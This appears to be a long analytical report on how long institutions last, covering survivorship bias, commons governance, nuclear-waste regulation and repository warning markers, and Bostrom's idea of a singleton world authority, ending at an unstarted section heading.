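*Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited* (Cizakca 2010) uses registers from the city of Bursa between 1555 and 1823 to trace 761 cash waqfs, endowments that lent out money and spent the interest on good causes. Of these, 148 (19%) lasted more than a century, compared with about 7% of constitutions. Cizakca considers 19% a minimum, because clerks often left out the information needed to follow a waqf from one register to the next. But the 761 seem to include only waqfs that appeared in more than one register, and he chose registers about 20 years apart. That would leave out many waqfs that failed quickly, and so overstate the share that lasted.

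### How many would last a thousand years by luck

It is tempting to look at the oldest institutions and copy whatever they have in common. Survivorship bias makes this unreliable. Suppose that people found 10,000 institutions, all with the same constant hazard and a mean life of 150 years. The share that reach a thousand years is

e^(−1000/150) ≈ 0.13%,

or about 13 of the 10,000. These 13 are no better designed than the rest. Each can expect another 150 years, and has about a 1 in 790 chance of another thousand.

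A historian who studied only the 13 survivors would probably find a feature that most of them shared, even if it had not helped them last. Suppose half of the original 10,000 elected their leaders, and this had no effect on how long they lasted. There is still about a 5% chance that at least ten of the 13 survivors will have elected leaders. If the historian checks 20 unrelated features of this kind, the chance that at least one will be that common among the survivors is about 61%.

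Luck alone may explain why Venice lasted so long, since the number of Ciliberti's empires that lasted over a thousand years is about what a constant hazard predicts. The papacy is harder to explain by luck alone. If institutions faced a constant hazard and lasted 150 years on average, there would be only about a 3% chance that any of 10,000 would last 1,900 years. A single institution with the abbeys' lower hazard would have about the same chance. The papacy has therefore probably been both lucky and sturdier than most institutions.

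### Testing the explanations for long life

Ostrom found no specific rules that all successful commons shared, so she proposed eight broader principles. A resource and its users should have clear boundaries, and people should take in proportion to what they contribute. Most users should be able to take part in changing the rules. Monitors should answer to the users, penalties should start small, and there should be a cheap way to settle disputes. The government should accept the users' right to organise, and large systems should be made up of layers of smaller ones.

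These principles have better support than a list of traits drawn only from survivors. According to the Ostrom Workshop's *Ostrom Design Principles*, failed cases usually lack them. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) analysed 91 studies and found the principles well supported. But an institution can manage a forest or fishery well without lasting a thousand years.

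England's commons had many of the same features as Törbel's, but most of them disappeared. Villagers shared pasture, limited the number of animals and fined offenders in local courts. But landowners could profit by fencing the land off, and between 1604 and 1914 Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure acts covering about a fifth of England. Ostrom (2009), in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, argues that users can often make workable rules without outside enforcement. Although local monitoring could keep neighbours in check, it could not stop Parliament, so users still depend on the state not to override their rules.

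A steady supply of new members and a powerful protector do not guarantee survival. The Knights Templar and the Knights Hospitaller were both military orders of the twelfth century that recruited across Europe, owned a great deal of land and had the pope's protection. King Philip IV of France arrested the Templars in his kingdom in 1307, and Pope Clement V, under pressure from Philip, dissolved their order in 1312. The Hospitallers received much of the Templars' property and still exist as the Order of Malta, so the features the two orders shared can't explain why only one survived.

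A better explanation may be that rivals had little to gain from ending some of these institutions. Nobody could gain much by conquering Törbel's pastures or stopping the rebuilding at Ise, whereas the abbeys and waqfs owned enough land to tempt any government short of money. But Napoleon destroyed the Venetian republic in 1797, although it was by then weak, neutral and no threat to anyone, and handed the city to Austria as part of a peace settlement.

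Adaptability also seems to help institutions last. The Hospitallers lost one base after another, ending with Malta in 1798, and turned from warfare to medical charity. The order survived, but it gave up its military task. An institution that guarded a dangerous technology would be no use if it survived by finding other work. Its founders would want it to adapt its methods but keep its purpose, the opposite of what Hurrem's waqf did.

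### Suppressing a danger that others want to create

Keeping existential risk low would mean stopping people, perhaps backed by a government, from building or doing things they want to. Few long-lived institutions have had a task like this. The carpenters who maintained the shrine at Ise faced no one who wanted it to decay, and Dutch water boards mostly work to keep out the sea.

Managing a commons partly resembles keeping existential risk low. Each farmer in Törbel or Valencia could gain by grazing an extra cow or taking extra water, and the community had to prevent this for centuries. But neighbours can see a cow, one extra cow does little harm, and a fine can make up for it. Valencia's court still hears cases, so it has never ended cheating altogether. Irrigation can tolerate some cheating, but nobody would be left to recover from the release of a pathogen that caused human extinction.

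People also endangered the land that the water boards protected. Peat was valuable fuel, and digging it turned large areas of Holland into lakes that threatened the land around them. The boards restricted digging near dykes, but much land was still lost. In 1574, the Dutch rebel government, fighting for its survival, had dykes cut to flood out a Spanish army besieging Leiden, and the boards responsible for the dykes could not prevent it.

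Venice had to control plague, which spread through trade. It opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423 and later quarantined ships and goods from infected ports. Merchants lost money during quarantine, so they had good reason to evade it. Venice's health office lasted about three centuries and probably prevented many outbreaks, but plague still killed about a third of the city's people in 1630 and 1631.

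The Catholic Church, one of the oldest institutions, tried to restrict weapons. In 1139, a Church council under Pope Innocent II banned using crossbows against Christians. Christian armies kept using them against each other for more than three hundred years, and a crossbow bolt killed King Richard I of England in 1199.

The Chinese case is a closer parallel still, because gunpowder was a new weapon and China's rulers wanted to keep it from their rivals. In 1067, the imperial government banned people in two northern regions from selling foreigners saltpetre and sulphur, the hardest gunpowder ingredients to find. By 1221, the Jurchen, who had conquered northern China, were attacking Chinese cities with iron gunpowder bombs. The ban had failed within about 150 years, while the office of emperor lasted nearly seven centuries more.

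## What nuclear-waste rules assume about future institutions

Nuclear waste is one of the few dangers for which governments have had to state how long they will rely on future institutions to control it. Most of the periods they chose are between 30 and 500 years, although some of the waste stays hazardous for a million years.

| Rule or plan | Waste | Years of control assumed |
|---|---|---|
| US standard for deep disposal (40 CFR 191) | Spent fuel and other long-lived waste | 100 at most, for guards, maintenance and monitoring |
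| Markers and records at WIPP, New Mexico | Military waste containing plutonium | Several hundred at most; regulator granted none |
| US rule for shallow burial (10 CFR 61) | Low-level waste | 100 at most |
| Shallow sites in EU countries | Mostly short-lived waste | None, or 30 to 300 |
| La Manche, France | Same, with some long-lived waste possible | At least 500 |
| US storage of spent fuel if no repository opens | Spent fuel | No limit |

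### Why the waste lasts and how burial works

Spent fuel contains radioactive substances that decay at very different speeds. Mraz (2018), in *Knowledge Preservation for Nuclear Waste Repositories*, gives half-lives of about 30 years for caesium-137, 24,000 years for plutonium-239 and 15.7 million years for iodine-129. After 300 years, only a thousandth of the caesium remains, but 99% of the plutonium does, and three-quarters of the plutonium is left even after 10,000 years. A deep repository keeps this material away from people by putting it in corrosion-resistant containers several hundred metres underground, in rock through which little water flows. The containers keep water off the waste for as long as they last, and the rock then slows and dilutes whatever leaks out. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987 as the only candidate site for US spent fuel. The plan there was for tunnels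 about 300 metres below the surface and 300 metres above the water table, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). Nobody has to maintain such a repository once workers have sealed it, a property called *passive safety*.

### A hundred years of credit

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its first standard for deep disposal, 40 CFR 191, in 1985. It limits how much radioactivity may escape over 10,000 years, with the aim of keeping extra deaths worldwide to no more than 1,000 in that time. A developer has to show by calculation that a site will probably stay within the limit, so EPA had to decide what developers could assume about people.

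The standard separates active from passive institutional control. Active control, as EPA (1985) defines it, includes maintaining a site, cleaning up leaks, monitoring, and keeping people out by guards or similar means. Passive control relies on markers, archives and land-use rules. Under EPA's *Assurance requirements* (2006), active control should continue for as long as practicable, but developers may not assume in the safety calculation that it will last more than 100 years after disposal, even if they plan to guard the site for longer.

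The 100-year limit is a precaution rather than a forecast. EPA notes in its guidance that the federal government is committed to keeping ownership of these sites, yet calculations must assume that active control prevents no leaks after the first century. That assumption is pessimistic about the second century, though counting on control throughout the first is optimistic. If modern states ended at the same constant rate as Ciliberti's empires, 71% would last 100 years, 37% would last 300 and 19% would last 500.

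Regulators often allow longer periods for shallow burial, because most of that waste decays much sooner. France uses 300 years, which is ten half-lives of caesium-137. Mraz cites a 2017 European Commission review which found that EU countries planned either no control after closing their shallow sites or 30 to 300 years of it. Few had detailed plans for any kind of site after closure. At the French site of La Manche, which took waste from 1969 to 1994, the early operators' practices left it unclear exactly what the site holds. It may therefore hold long-lived waste too, and the French waste agency, Andra, has said that it must monitor the site for at least 500 years. Judging by how long empires have lasted, France would more likely than not have to hand a 300-year task to a successor state. The Dutch water boards and Valencia's irrigation court show that such a handover is possible, but the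 rules do not require anyone to estimate how likely it is.

### The request for credit at WIPP

The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository about 650 metres down in a salt bed in New Mexico, takes plutonium-contaminated waste from the US weapons programme. The main way that waste could reach the surface is through a borehole, because companies drill for oil and gas nearby. The EPA's standard advises against sites where people are likely to look for minerals, unless other advantages make up for it.

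EPA's *Active institutional controls* applies the 100-year limit to WIPP. The rule for passive controls is looser. EPA's *Passive institutional controls* allows the Department of Energy (DOE), which runs the site, to ask for credit in the form of a lower assumed rate of drilling. DOE must show that future drillers would find and understand the warnings. The credit can last no more than several hundred years and can never reduce the chance of intrusion to zero.

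In its 1996 application, DOE asked for nearly all the credit the rule allowed, assuming that markers and records would prevent 99% of drilling into the repository between 100 and 700 years after closure. In May 1998, EPA certified the site but refused the credit, mainly because DOE had not derived the figure through a formal process for collecting expert judgement.

The credit would have cut the expected number of boreholes by only 6%, because it assumed that warnings would prevent 99% of drilling for just 600 of the 9,900 years after active control ends. Within those 600 years, the effect would have been large. Mraz reports a later EPA prediction, based on past drilling in the region, of 67 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years. At that rate, there would be about four per square kilometre in 600 years without the warnings, and one per 25 square kilometres with them. Based on more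 recent drilling, the forecast for the whole period is 148 per square kilometre. It has more than doubled within a generation because the oil industry changed.

### From ten thousand years to a million

Congress exempted Yucca Mountain from 40 CFR 191 in 1992 and told EPA to write a separate standard, "based upon and consistent with" advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In the resulting report, *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a National Research Council committee found no scientific basis for limiting the standard to 10,000 years. The greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after disposal, when the containers have failed, and the site's geology is stable enough to allow calculations for about a million years.

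The committee was much less confident about predicting the behaviour of human society, which it considered beyond scientific analysis over such periods. It concluded that nobody can estimate how often people will drill into a repository in the far future, and advised regulators to assume one intrusion and calculate how much harm it would do. Congress had also asked whether oversight after closure could prevent an unreasonable risk of someone breaching the repository. The committee answered that it was not reasonable to assume that it could.

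EPA nevertheless chose a period of 10,000 years in its 2001 standard. It argued that computer models were too unreliable beyond that point, that other countries used the same period, and that the committee had not fully considered how climate and human behaviour might change. DOE agreed, and told EPA that a much longer period would be "unprecedented, unworkable, and probably unimplementable". Nevada and several environmental groups sued.

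In July 2004 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the 10,000-year limit on narrow grounds. The law required a standard consistent with the Academy's advice, and EPA had adopted a limit that the Academy had explicitly rejected. The judges said EPA could have adjusted the advice to suit its policy concerns, so the ruling is not evidence that anyone can predict a repository's safety for a million years.

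EPA's replacement rule, *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008), sets two limits. For the first 10,000 years, the most exposed local residents may receive no more than 15 millirem a year from the repository. From then until a million years, the limit is 100 millirem a year. According to the National Research Council, 100 millirem is the usual limit for all man-made sources combined, excluding medicine, and countries typically allot only 10 to 30 millirem of that to high-level waste. The rule therefore covers a million years but gives people less protection after the first 10,000.

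The million-year standard also avoids predicting society. Its limit protects an imaginary resident who lives as people in the nearby town of Amargosa Valley do now. This is a sensible way to test rock and metal, since any forecast of how people will live in 500,000 years would be a guess. But it means the standard contains no estimate of how long any institution will last.

The project itself soon showed how short political commitments can be. DOE applied for a licence in June 2008, and the new standard took effect that November. The Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, 23 years after Yucca Mountain was chosen, and Congress stopped funding the project in 2011.

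### How controls have worked so far

A second National Research Council committee studied the sites where the United States had made nuclear weapons. Its report, *Long-Term Institutional Management of U.S. Department of Energy Legacy Waste Sites* (2000), estimated that 109 of 144 sites would never be clean enough for unrestricted use. They would need fences, deed restrictions and monitoring for as long as the contamination lasted. The committee advised the Department of Energy to assume in its planning that many of these measures, and many of the physical barriers, would eventually fail. It based this judgement on case studies and on what was known about organisations, and did not give a failure rate.

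Chemical dumps offer a longer record. The Nuclear Energy Agency, a body of mostly wealthy countries that use nuclear power, thought them relevant enough to publish a study in March 2014 on why people lose information about conventional waste. The study appears in the agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2018). The best-known chemical dump is Love Canal in New York State. The Hooker chemical company sold the site to the local school board for one dollar in 1953, with a warning in the deed about the buried chemicals. The board built a school there, and developers built houses next to it. In 1978, after chemicals had seeped into basements, the state began to move families out. The warning had survived for 25 years, but many of the home buyers had never heard of it.

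Germany's Asse mine went wrong even faster. Between 1967 and 1978, a government research centre put about 126,000 drums of low- and intermediate-level waste into this old salt mine in Lower Saxony. The salt was supposed to keep the waste dry, but miners had dug close to the edge of the deposit, and by 1988 groundwater was flowing in. The public learned only in 2008 that the operator had been handling contaminated brine for years. The federal government replaced the operator, and in 2009 it announced that the mine held about 28 kilograms of plutonium, not the 9.6 in earlier records. A 2013 law requires the present operator to remove the waste, and the operator planned to start in 2033.

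At Love Canal and Asse, the owners, agencies and archives formally survived, but controls failed because officials kept poor records, ignored warnings or had reasons to keep quiet. Both sites are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often controls fail.

### Passive safety against rolling stewardship

Most waste agencies conclude that they should seal the waste in deep rock and not rely on anyone to look after it. Supporters of *rolling stewardship* instead want each generation to keep the waste where it can monitor it and repair the containers, then pass it on with the knowledge and money to do the same. Mraz dates the idea to 1999 and notes that it has stayed outside mainstream research. Its best-known advocates are Canadian campaigners against nuclear power, some of whom suggest a formal handover every 20 years or so, like the rebuilding at Ise.

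One argument for passive safety is that states rarely last long enough to guard the waste. If they ended as often as Ciliberti's empires did, about 34 states in succession would have to guard it over 10,000 years. If the guard had a 99% chance of surviving each change of state, it would have about a 71% chance of surviving them all. With a 90% chance each time, that falls to about 3%. Wars also put stored fuel at risk directly. Russian troops captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022, with spent fuel standing in casks outdoors. Ukrainian staff kept working there under occupation, but nobody had planned for safety to depend on that. Another argument is that it would be unfair for the people who used the electricity to leave later generations the permanent job of guarding its waste.

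Supporters of rolling stewardship have a good answer to part of this. As the National Research Council's 1995 committee acknowledged, nobody can test the predictions that passive safety depends on, because no experiment can run for thousands of years. At Asse, experts' predictions proved wrong within a decade or two. Germany can still try to fix that mistake because people were in the mine measuring the water. If Germany had sealed the mine in 1978, the first sign of trouble might have been contamination in a well. Later generations may also find better ways to treat the waste, but they can use them only if they can reach it.

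The choice depends largely on how much neglect each arrangement can survive. A missed handover need not be a disaster if someone resumes the job in time, so the calculation above overstates the risk of stewardship if the casks are sturdy. But US regulators expect to replace storage casks about once a century, and the break in rebuilding at Ise lasted longer than that. A gap that long could leave fuel leaking at the surface, but it would not affect a well-chosen repository. The case for passive safety is therefore much stronger over ten thousand years or more. Passive safety is possible here because buried waste stays where it is, which is not true of most sources of existential risk. There is still a good case for monitoring the waste for the first century or two, when design errors are most likely to come to light and the responsible institutions are most likely to exist.

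Most official plans now combine safety that doesn't depend on people with some continued oversight. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019) describes repositories whose safety "should not rely on human maintenance or intervention", but adds that there is no intention to abandon them or lose oversight. Even the 1985 US standard requires that sites be monitored after disposal and that workers be able to remove most of the waste for a reasonable time.

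### Repositories in 2026

Passive safety begins only when a repository is full and sealed, so it also depends on institutions working for about a century beforehand. Finland is furthest along. In 1983 its government set a target of 2020 for starting to bury spent fuel, and Finnish authorities have kept to roughly the same plan. The company Posiva has dug the Onkalo repository more than 400 metres down in the bedrock at Olkiluoto. It applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, began a trial run without real fuel in 2024, and aimed to start disposal in 2026. It expects to seal the tunnels in the 2120s.

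Sweden's government approved a similar repository at Forsmark in January 2022. Construction started in January 2025, and the first fuel should arrive in the late 2030s. In France, Andra applied in January 2023 to build a repository called Cigéo in clay about 500 metres below the village of Bure. French law requires that later generations be able to change course or retrieve the waste for at least 100 years. Cigéo would therefore depend on people to look after it until it closes, in about the middle of the next century, and after that it is meant to stay safe without them.

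The United States opened the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository for defense waste, in 1999. The plant closed for nearly three years after a drum burst in 2014 because workers had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter. The country has no repository for spent fuel. Congress had ordered the Department of Energy (DOE) to begin collecting the fuel from power companies by 1998. DOE never did, and the government has paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages. Over 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel now sit in pools and casks, mostly at the plants that produced it. In January 2026 DOE invited states to say whether they would host new nuclear campuses, which could include waste disposal.

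Until a site opens, the United States is practising rolling stewardship by default. In 2014 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the storage, examined what would happen if no repository ever opened. It assumed that institutions would guard the fuel indefinitely and move it to new casks every hundred years. Its chair, Allison Macfarlane, objected that the commission should also have studied what would happen if those institutions failed. The D.C. Circuit upheld the commission's approach in 2016. US regulators may therefore assume that unburied waste will be guarded indefinitely, even though they may count on guards for only a century after waste is buried.

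## Markers, archives and expert estimates for nuclear waste sites

Once nobody guards a sealed repository, the main danger from people is that someone will drill or dig into it without knowing what is there. Since the early 1980s, waste agencies have asked scientists, linguists and artists how to warn people up to 10,000 years from now. Nobody can test a warning for that long, but there is some historical evidence on the designs' assumptions about how knowledge survives.

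### The relay and the atomic priesthood

In 1981, before the United States had chosen a site for its spent fuel, the Human Interference Task Force studied for the Department of Energy (DOE) how to keep people from disturbing a repository. One of its consultants, Thomas Sebeok, a linguist who specialized in semiotics (the study of signs), argued in *Pandora's Box* (1982) that no single message would stay reliable for 10,000 years. Languages change until later readers can't understand them, symbols depend on conventions that people forget, and pictures are often ambiguous.

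He instead proposed a relay, in which the people who buried the waste would write a warning for only the next three generations, in ordinary English with simple pictures. A second message would ask their descendants to renew the warning in about 250 years, in whatever form then worked best, and to pass on the same request. An interval of 250 years is sensible, because most English speakers can still read the American Declaration of Independence of 1776. But 10,000 years would take 39 renewals, and even if each had a 99% chance of success, the chance of all of them succeeding would be only about 68%. That is somewhat pessimistic, because a late renewal would do no harm if people could still read the old message.

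To make sure the renewals happened, Sebeok suggested an "atomic priesthood", a committee of physicists, linguists, anthropologists and other experts that would choose its own members and be independent of the government. Its members would know the truth about the site, while everyone else would learn a legend, retold in a yearly ritual, that gave them superstitious reasons to stay away. Sebeok called this a "false trail". The physicist Alvin Weinberg had already written about a nuclear priesthood in 1972, in connection with guarding nuclear materials. According to Progressive Geographies' *Thomas Sebeok, Umberto Eco and the Semiotics of Nuclear Waste* (2025), the task force left Sebeok's version out of its final report and nobody ever adopted it.

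One objection is that the plan depends on deceiving the public. If people found out the legend was false, they might stop believing the real warning too. A legend can also attract people, especially if retelling turns a cursed place into one with buried treasure. Secrecy would make the priesthood hard to hold to account, and its members could use their authority for their own ends or hide a leak.

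The priesthood would also have to last. Even the papacy would have to reach about five times its present age to last 10,000 years. Sebeok asked specialists in folklore for a precedent, and they could think only of the curses on Egyptian tombs, which had not kept robbers out. He conceded that nothing could ensure that later generations would obey. The idea's advantage is that people can keep up a taboo without understanding radiation, which might matter if scientific knowledge were lost.

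### Four teams imagine the future of WIPP

Sandia National Laboratories later ran two formal expert exercises for WIPP, the repository for military waste in New Mexico. *Expert Judgment on Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Hora, von Winterfeldt and Trauth, 1991) describes one, on how future societies might break into the repository by accident. An outside committee chose 16 experts in fields such as law, physics, political science and futures research, and grouped them into four teams by where they lived. The experts toured the site and were trained to express their judgements as probabilities. The teams then worked separately and returned to give their estimates.

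Each team constructed its scenarios of the future differently. The Boston team listed ways into the repository and worked backwards to the kinds of society that might use them. The Southwest team considered who would control the area and whether technology would advance, decline or fluctuate. Washington A based its scenarios on how heavily people would use natural resources, and Washington B combined levels of wealth and technology, resource prices, climate and quality of government.

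| Team | Control or knowledge of the site | Chance of breaking into the waste within 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 5–31% chance that people in the far future know exactly what is there, depending on their technology | 3.7% by drilling for oil and gas |
| Southwest | 0.1% chance that the United States keeps control throughout | 6.9% by drilling or excavation |
| Washington A | Very unlikely after 200 years (three members); possible for 2,000 years (one member) | 20% by exploring for and extracting resources |
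| Washington B | 80% chance of prudent and effective government control for the first 200 years, 33% after that | 1% by drilling for oil and gas; 3% by archaeological or scientific digging |

The last column covers different activities, so Hora and colleagues advise against combining the figures across teams. Their comparison also includes some deliberate intrusions. For example, the Boston team's estimates give a 49% chance that people would reopen WIPP to store more waste.

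The Southwest team's estimate of 0.1% implies an average hazard of about 1 in 1,450 per year, just over a fifth of the rate at which Ciliberti's empires ended. The estimate is therefore less pessimistic than it sounds.

### What expert estimates can show

Nobody can check expert probabilities for WIPP the way they can check a weather forecaster's, by counting how often it rains on days given a 70% chance. The outcome will be known too late to be useful, and there will be only one. Researchers sometimes test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but doing well on those questions may not mean an expert can predict events thousands of years ahead.

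Analysts can still check whether an expert's judgements are consistent. Members of the Southwest and Washington A teams estimated the overall probability of intrusion by intuition. They also estimated the probabilities of the separate steps that could lead to an intrusion, and analysts used these to calculate a second overall figure. A large gap between the two figures would show that an expert needed to think again, but a close match would not show that either was right.

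Some of the inputs can also be compared with later events. The Boston team's 3.7% comes from an expected 0.86 boreholes per square mile in the 300 years after guards leave, after which the team thought drilling for oil and gas would stop. WIPP covers about 0.2 square miles, and waste will fill 22% of that area. The expected number of boreholes that hit waste is therefore

0.86 × 0.2 × 0.22 ≈ 0.038,

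and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.038), or 3.7%. But the drilling forecast has since risen to 148 boreholes per square kilometre over 10,000 years, about 13 times the Boston team's rate. Putting that into the same calculation gives a chance of about 40%. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the Boston team allowed for some people knowing about the waste and avoiding it. Even so, an estimate for the next few centuries looked doubtful within a generation.

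Disagreement between experts can also show how little they know, which an average would hide. Three members of the Boston team separately estimated how often people would drill wells to inject liquid waste underground. Their estimates implied about a 1%, 29% and 82% chance of hitting WIPP's waste. They gave no reasons, and Hora and colleagues had less confidence in these figures than in the team's others.

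All four teams doubted that government control would continue. Their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent studies would be, because the experts lived in the same country at the same time and heard the same briefings. The exercise was more useful for finding dangers that planners had missed. For example, the teams pointed out that partial knowledge could be worse than none, since people who knew only that something was buried at the site might dig it up to see what it was.

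### Designing a marker

Two of the four teams advised considering whether to leave WIPP unmarked, because markers might attract the curious. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes the second exercise, in which two teams rejected this advice. The teams had 13 members in total, including astronomers, anthropologists, linguists and materials scientists. Team B argued that the site needed a warning even if it also drew visitors, because companies already drilled and mined nearby.

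Both teams designed systems in which simple messages led to more detailed ones. The shape of the site would show that people had made it. Short texts would say that something dangerous lay below, and longer ones would explain what it was, who had put it there and when. Rooms or buried capsules would hold technical details, with a periodic table to identify the waste and star charts to date it. (The positions of the stars shift slowly in a cycle of about 26,000 years.)

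Team A recommended "Menacing Earthworks", a ring of jagged earth banks around an open square. Granite walls inside the square would carry warnings in the six official languages of the United Nations and in Navajo, with a blank space for a later society to add its own. The team counted on people of any culture to find the place unpleasant and to recognise a frightened face. It distrusted picture stories, because people today can recognise the animals in cave paintings without knowing what the artists meant. Team B did use picture stories, but combined them with text and diagrams so that each could convey what the others missed.

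The best-known image from the project is the Landscape of Thorns, a field of giant stone spikes. Team A considered it but recommended the earthworks instead.

Much of the design addressed human behavior rather than weather. Team A wanted cheap materials in irregular blocks that nobody would want for building, and rooms with entrances too small for thieves to carry out a whole inscribed slab. Team B wanted warnings underground as well as on the surface, because vandals could reach those on the surface. It also wanted to mark only the area above the waste, not all 16 square miles of government land, because people who drilled safely in one part of a marked area might ignore the warnings above the waste.

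DOE's 2004 plan combines features from both teams: a large earth bank, granite monuments, buried warnings and rooms, and texts in seven languages. DOE intends to build the full system after WIPP closes.

### The missing probability

The chance that a marker works is the product of three others:

P(deters) = P(survives) × P(understood, if it survives) × P(heeded, if understood).

Sandia asked two teams to estimate how likely the markers were to survive, how likely people were to interpret them correctly, and how likely people were to obey them. Both teams gave the first two estimates, which fell with time. The chance of a correct interpretation also depended on the society's technology and on the type of intruder, such as a water driller or an archaeologist. Both teams declined to estimate whether people would obey a warning they understood. Team A said that anyone who dug after understanding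 the message would be intruding deliberately, and the rules did not cover deliberate intrusion. Team B thought a good warning would reduce the risk of intrusion but could not rule it out.

The exercise therefore never produced a probability that markers would deter people. If each of the three chances were 90%, the markers would work 73% of the time. DOE later asked its regulator to accept a 99% success rate for markers and records together. For markers alone to reach that rate, the three chances would have to average about 99.7%.

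### Several channels instead of one

The Nuclear Energy Agency took a broader approach in its programme on records, knowledge and memory, which ran from 2011 to 2018 with members from 14 countries. Records are documents, knowledge is the ability to understand them, and memory is the awareness that they exist. All three are necessary, because even a perfectly preserved archive is useless if nobody knows it exists or can understand it.

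The agency's final report of 2019 also changed the purpose of the warnings. Earlier American work was mostly meant to frighten people away, whereas the agency wanted to give them enough information to decide for themselves whether to open the repository. They might have a good reason to open it, such as repairing a fault or using the contents.

The programme developed two kinds of document. The *key information file* is a single document that describes a repository for readers with no special training. The *set of essential records* is a selection of technical documents that would let later experts understand how the repository works and assess its safety. It is important to choose these records while the repository is still operating, because a waste project produces more paper than anyone could search centuries later, and the people who know which documents are important will be gone.

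France had already done something similar for its closed site at La Manche. Its waste agency, Andra, keeps detailed records on long-lasting paper at the site and in the National Archives, and has written a summary for the public. But preserving records doesn't correct errors in them. The archives at the Asse mine understated its plutonium by almost two-thirds.

The Nuclear Energy Agency lists 35 ways of passing on information, in nine groups that include archives, markers, time capsules, museums, local traditions, land-use rules and international agreements. It recommends combining several that fail for different reasons and refer to one another. For example, a marker might give the location of an archive, and an archive in another country might show where the markers are. Some methods, like archives, depend on each generation to maintain them and pass them on. Others, like buried markers,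 could still be read in the far future even if every institution in between had collapsed.

If four independent channels each had a 50% chance of failing, the chance of all four failing would be about 6%. Adding a 20% chance of a disaster that destroyed them all would raise the total to about 25%, and no number of extra channels could bring it below 20%. Putting copies in different countries therefore helps more than adding another archive in the same capital.

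The agency's Expert Group on Awareness Preservation has continued this work and was still active in 2025. It focuses on the period after repositories close, which for Finland's Onkalo will begin in the 2120s. Most of the documents these plans depend on will therefore have to pass through several generations of staff before that period begins.

### How long messages have lasted

Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so no written message has lasted much more than half as long as these plans require. Some scripts have stayed in use for much of that time. People have read the Greek alphabet continuously for about 2,700 years, but knowledge of Egyptian hieroglyphs died out soon after the last known inscription in 394 CE. Nobody could read them again until Jean-François Champollion deciphered them in 1822. He relied heavily on the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree in hieroglyphs and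 Greek, but the decipherment still came more than 20 years after the stone's discovery.

Because literacy has never disappeared since it began, Team A assumed that scholars somewhere would always be able to translate its messages. The Rosetta Stone supports the team's decision to use several languages. But a driller in New Mexico would have to understand the warning before starting work, and a scholar on another continent might translate it too late.

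Archives have a mixed record. England's Domesday Book, a survey of landholding from 1086, is still legible after 940 years. In 1986 the BBC and its partners published a modern version on laser discs, and within about 15 years hardly any working machines could read them. Most of the documents in Ireland's Public Record Office, which dated back as far as the thirteenth century, burned in a single day in June 1922, during the civil war. Historians have since recovered some of them from copies kept elsewhere.

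A stone in the Japanese village of Aneyoshi is one of the clearest examples of a successful warning. Tsunamis in 1896 and 1933 killed nearly everyone there. The survivors moved uphill and put up the stone, which tells people not to build homes below it. Their descendants obeyed, and the tsunami of March 2011 stopped about 90 metres short of the stone and reached none of the houses. Hundreds of similar stones stand along Japan's coasts, but many other communities rebuilt on low ground. Fumihiko Imamura, who studies tsunamis at Tohoku University, said after the disaster that people take about three generations to forget.

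The Aneyoshi stone is an encouraging example, but it was only 78 years old, its readers spoke the same language as the people who wrote it, and their families had told them about the dead. Obeying it required no more than a walk to the harbour. WIPP's markers would have to work for people who have no such memories and who might be giving up valuable oil by obeying them.

In about 1110 BCE, officials in Thebes, Egypt, questioned a stonemason named Amenpanufer, and a papyrus records his confession. He and his accomplices had tunnelled into the tomb of King Sobekemsaf II, who had died more than 400 years earlier, stripped the gold from the bodies of the king and queen, and burned their coffins. Even if they were illiterate, as Sebeok presumed tomb robbers were, they knew they were in a royal tomb. They robbed it for the gold, although the state employed guards and punished the crime with death.

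WIPP's markers are not meant to stop deliberate robbers like Amenpanufer, and may not need to, because the site mostly holds contaminated tools, clothing and rubbish that few people would want. But a clear and widely copied record of where a deadly pathogen is stored, or how to make one, would help anyone who wanted to use it as well as warn careful people.

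## Whether a lasting government would keep existential risk low

Warnings and archives can protect people who want to avoid a danger, but stopping people who want to cause one takes police, inspectors and some power over states. Some writers think only a single world authority could do this reliably enough to keep existential risk low, while others fear that such an authority would itself become an existential catastrophe.

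### A single highest authority

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control matters such as taxes and territory. It could be a world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. Even a moral code could qualify if it spread everywhere and people found it in their interest to follow and enforce it.

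A singleton could stop arms races and wasteful races for resources in space, which independent states may be unable to do. Rival states often build weapons that all of them would be safer without, because none can trust the others to hold back. A singleton would have to keep stopping these races for as long as rivals could reappear, which may be forever. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and mind control let it block every internal challenge.

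Much of this stability comes from the definition, since a government that someone can overthrow is not a singleton. No government so far has been that secure. The historical record is therefore evidence about whether people could build a singleton, but it provides little evidence about how long one would last. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that one will eventually form, partly because societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. But the number of states has risen since 1945, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired.

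Bostrom's main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, all of civilisation goes bad with it. A badly governed state today may fall behind its competitors, or other states may intervene. Its people can emigrate, import foreign inventions or copy a more successful country. None of this would help under a bad singleton. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it, which would preserve some examples to learn from, but only for as long as the central authority allowed it.

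### The vulnerable world

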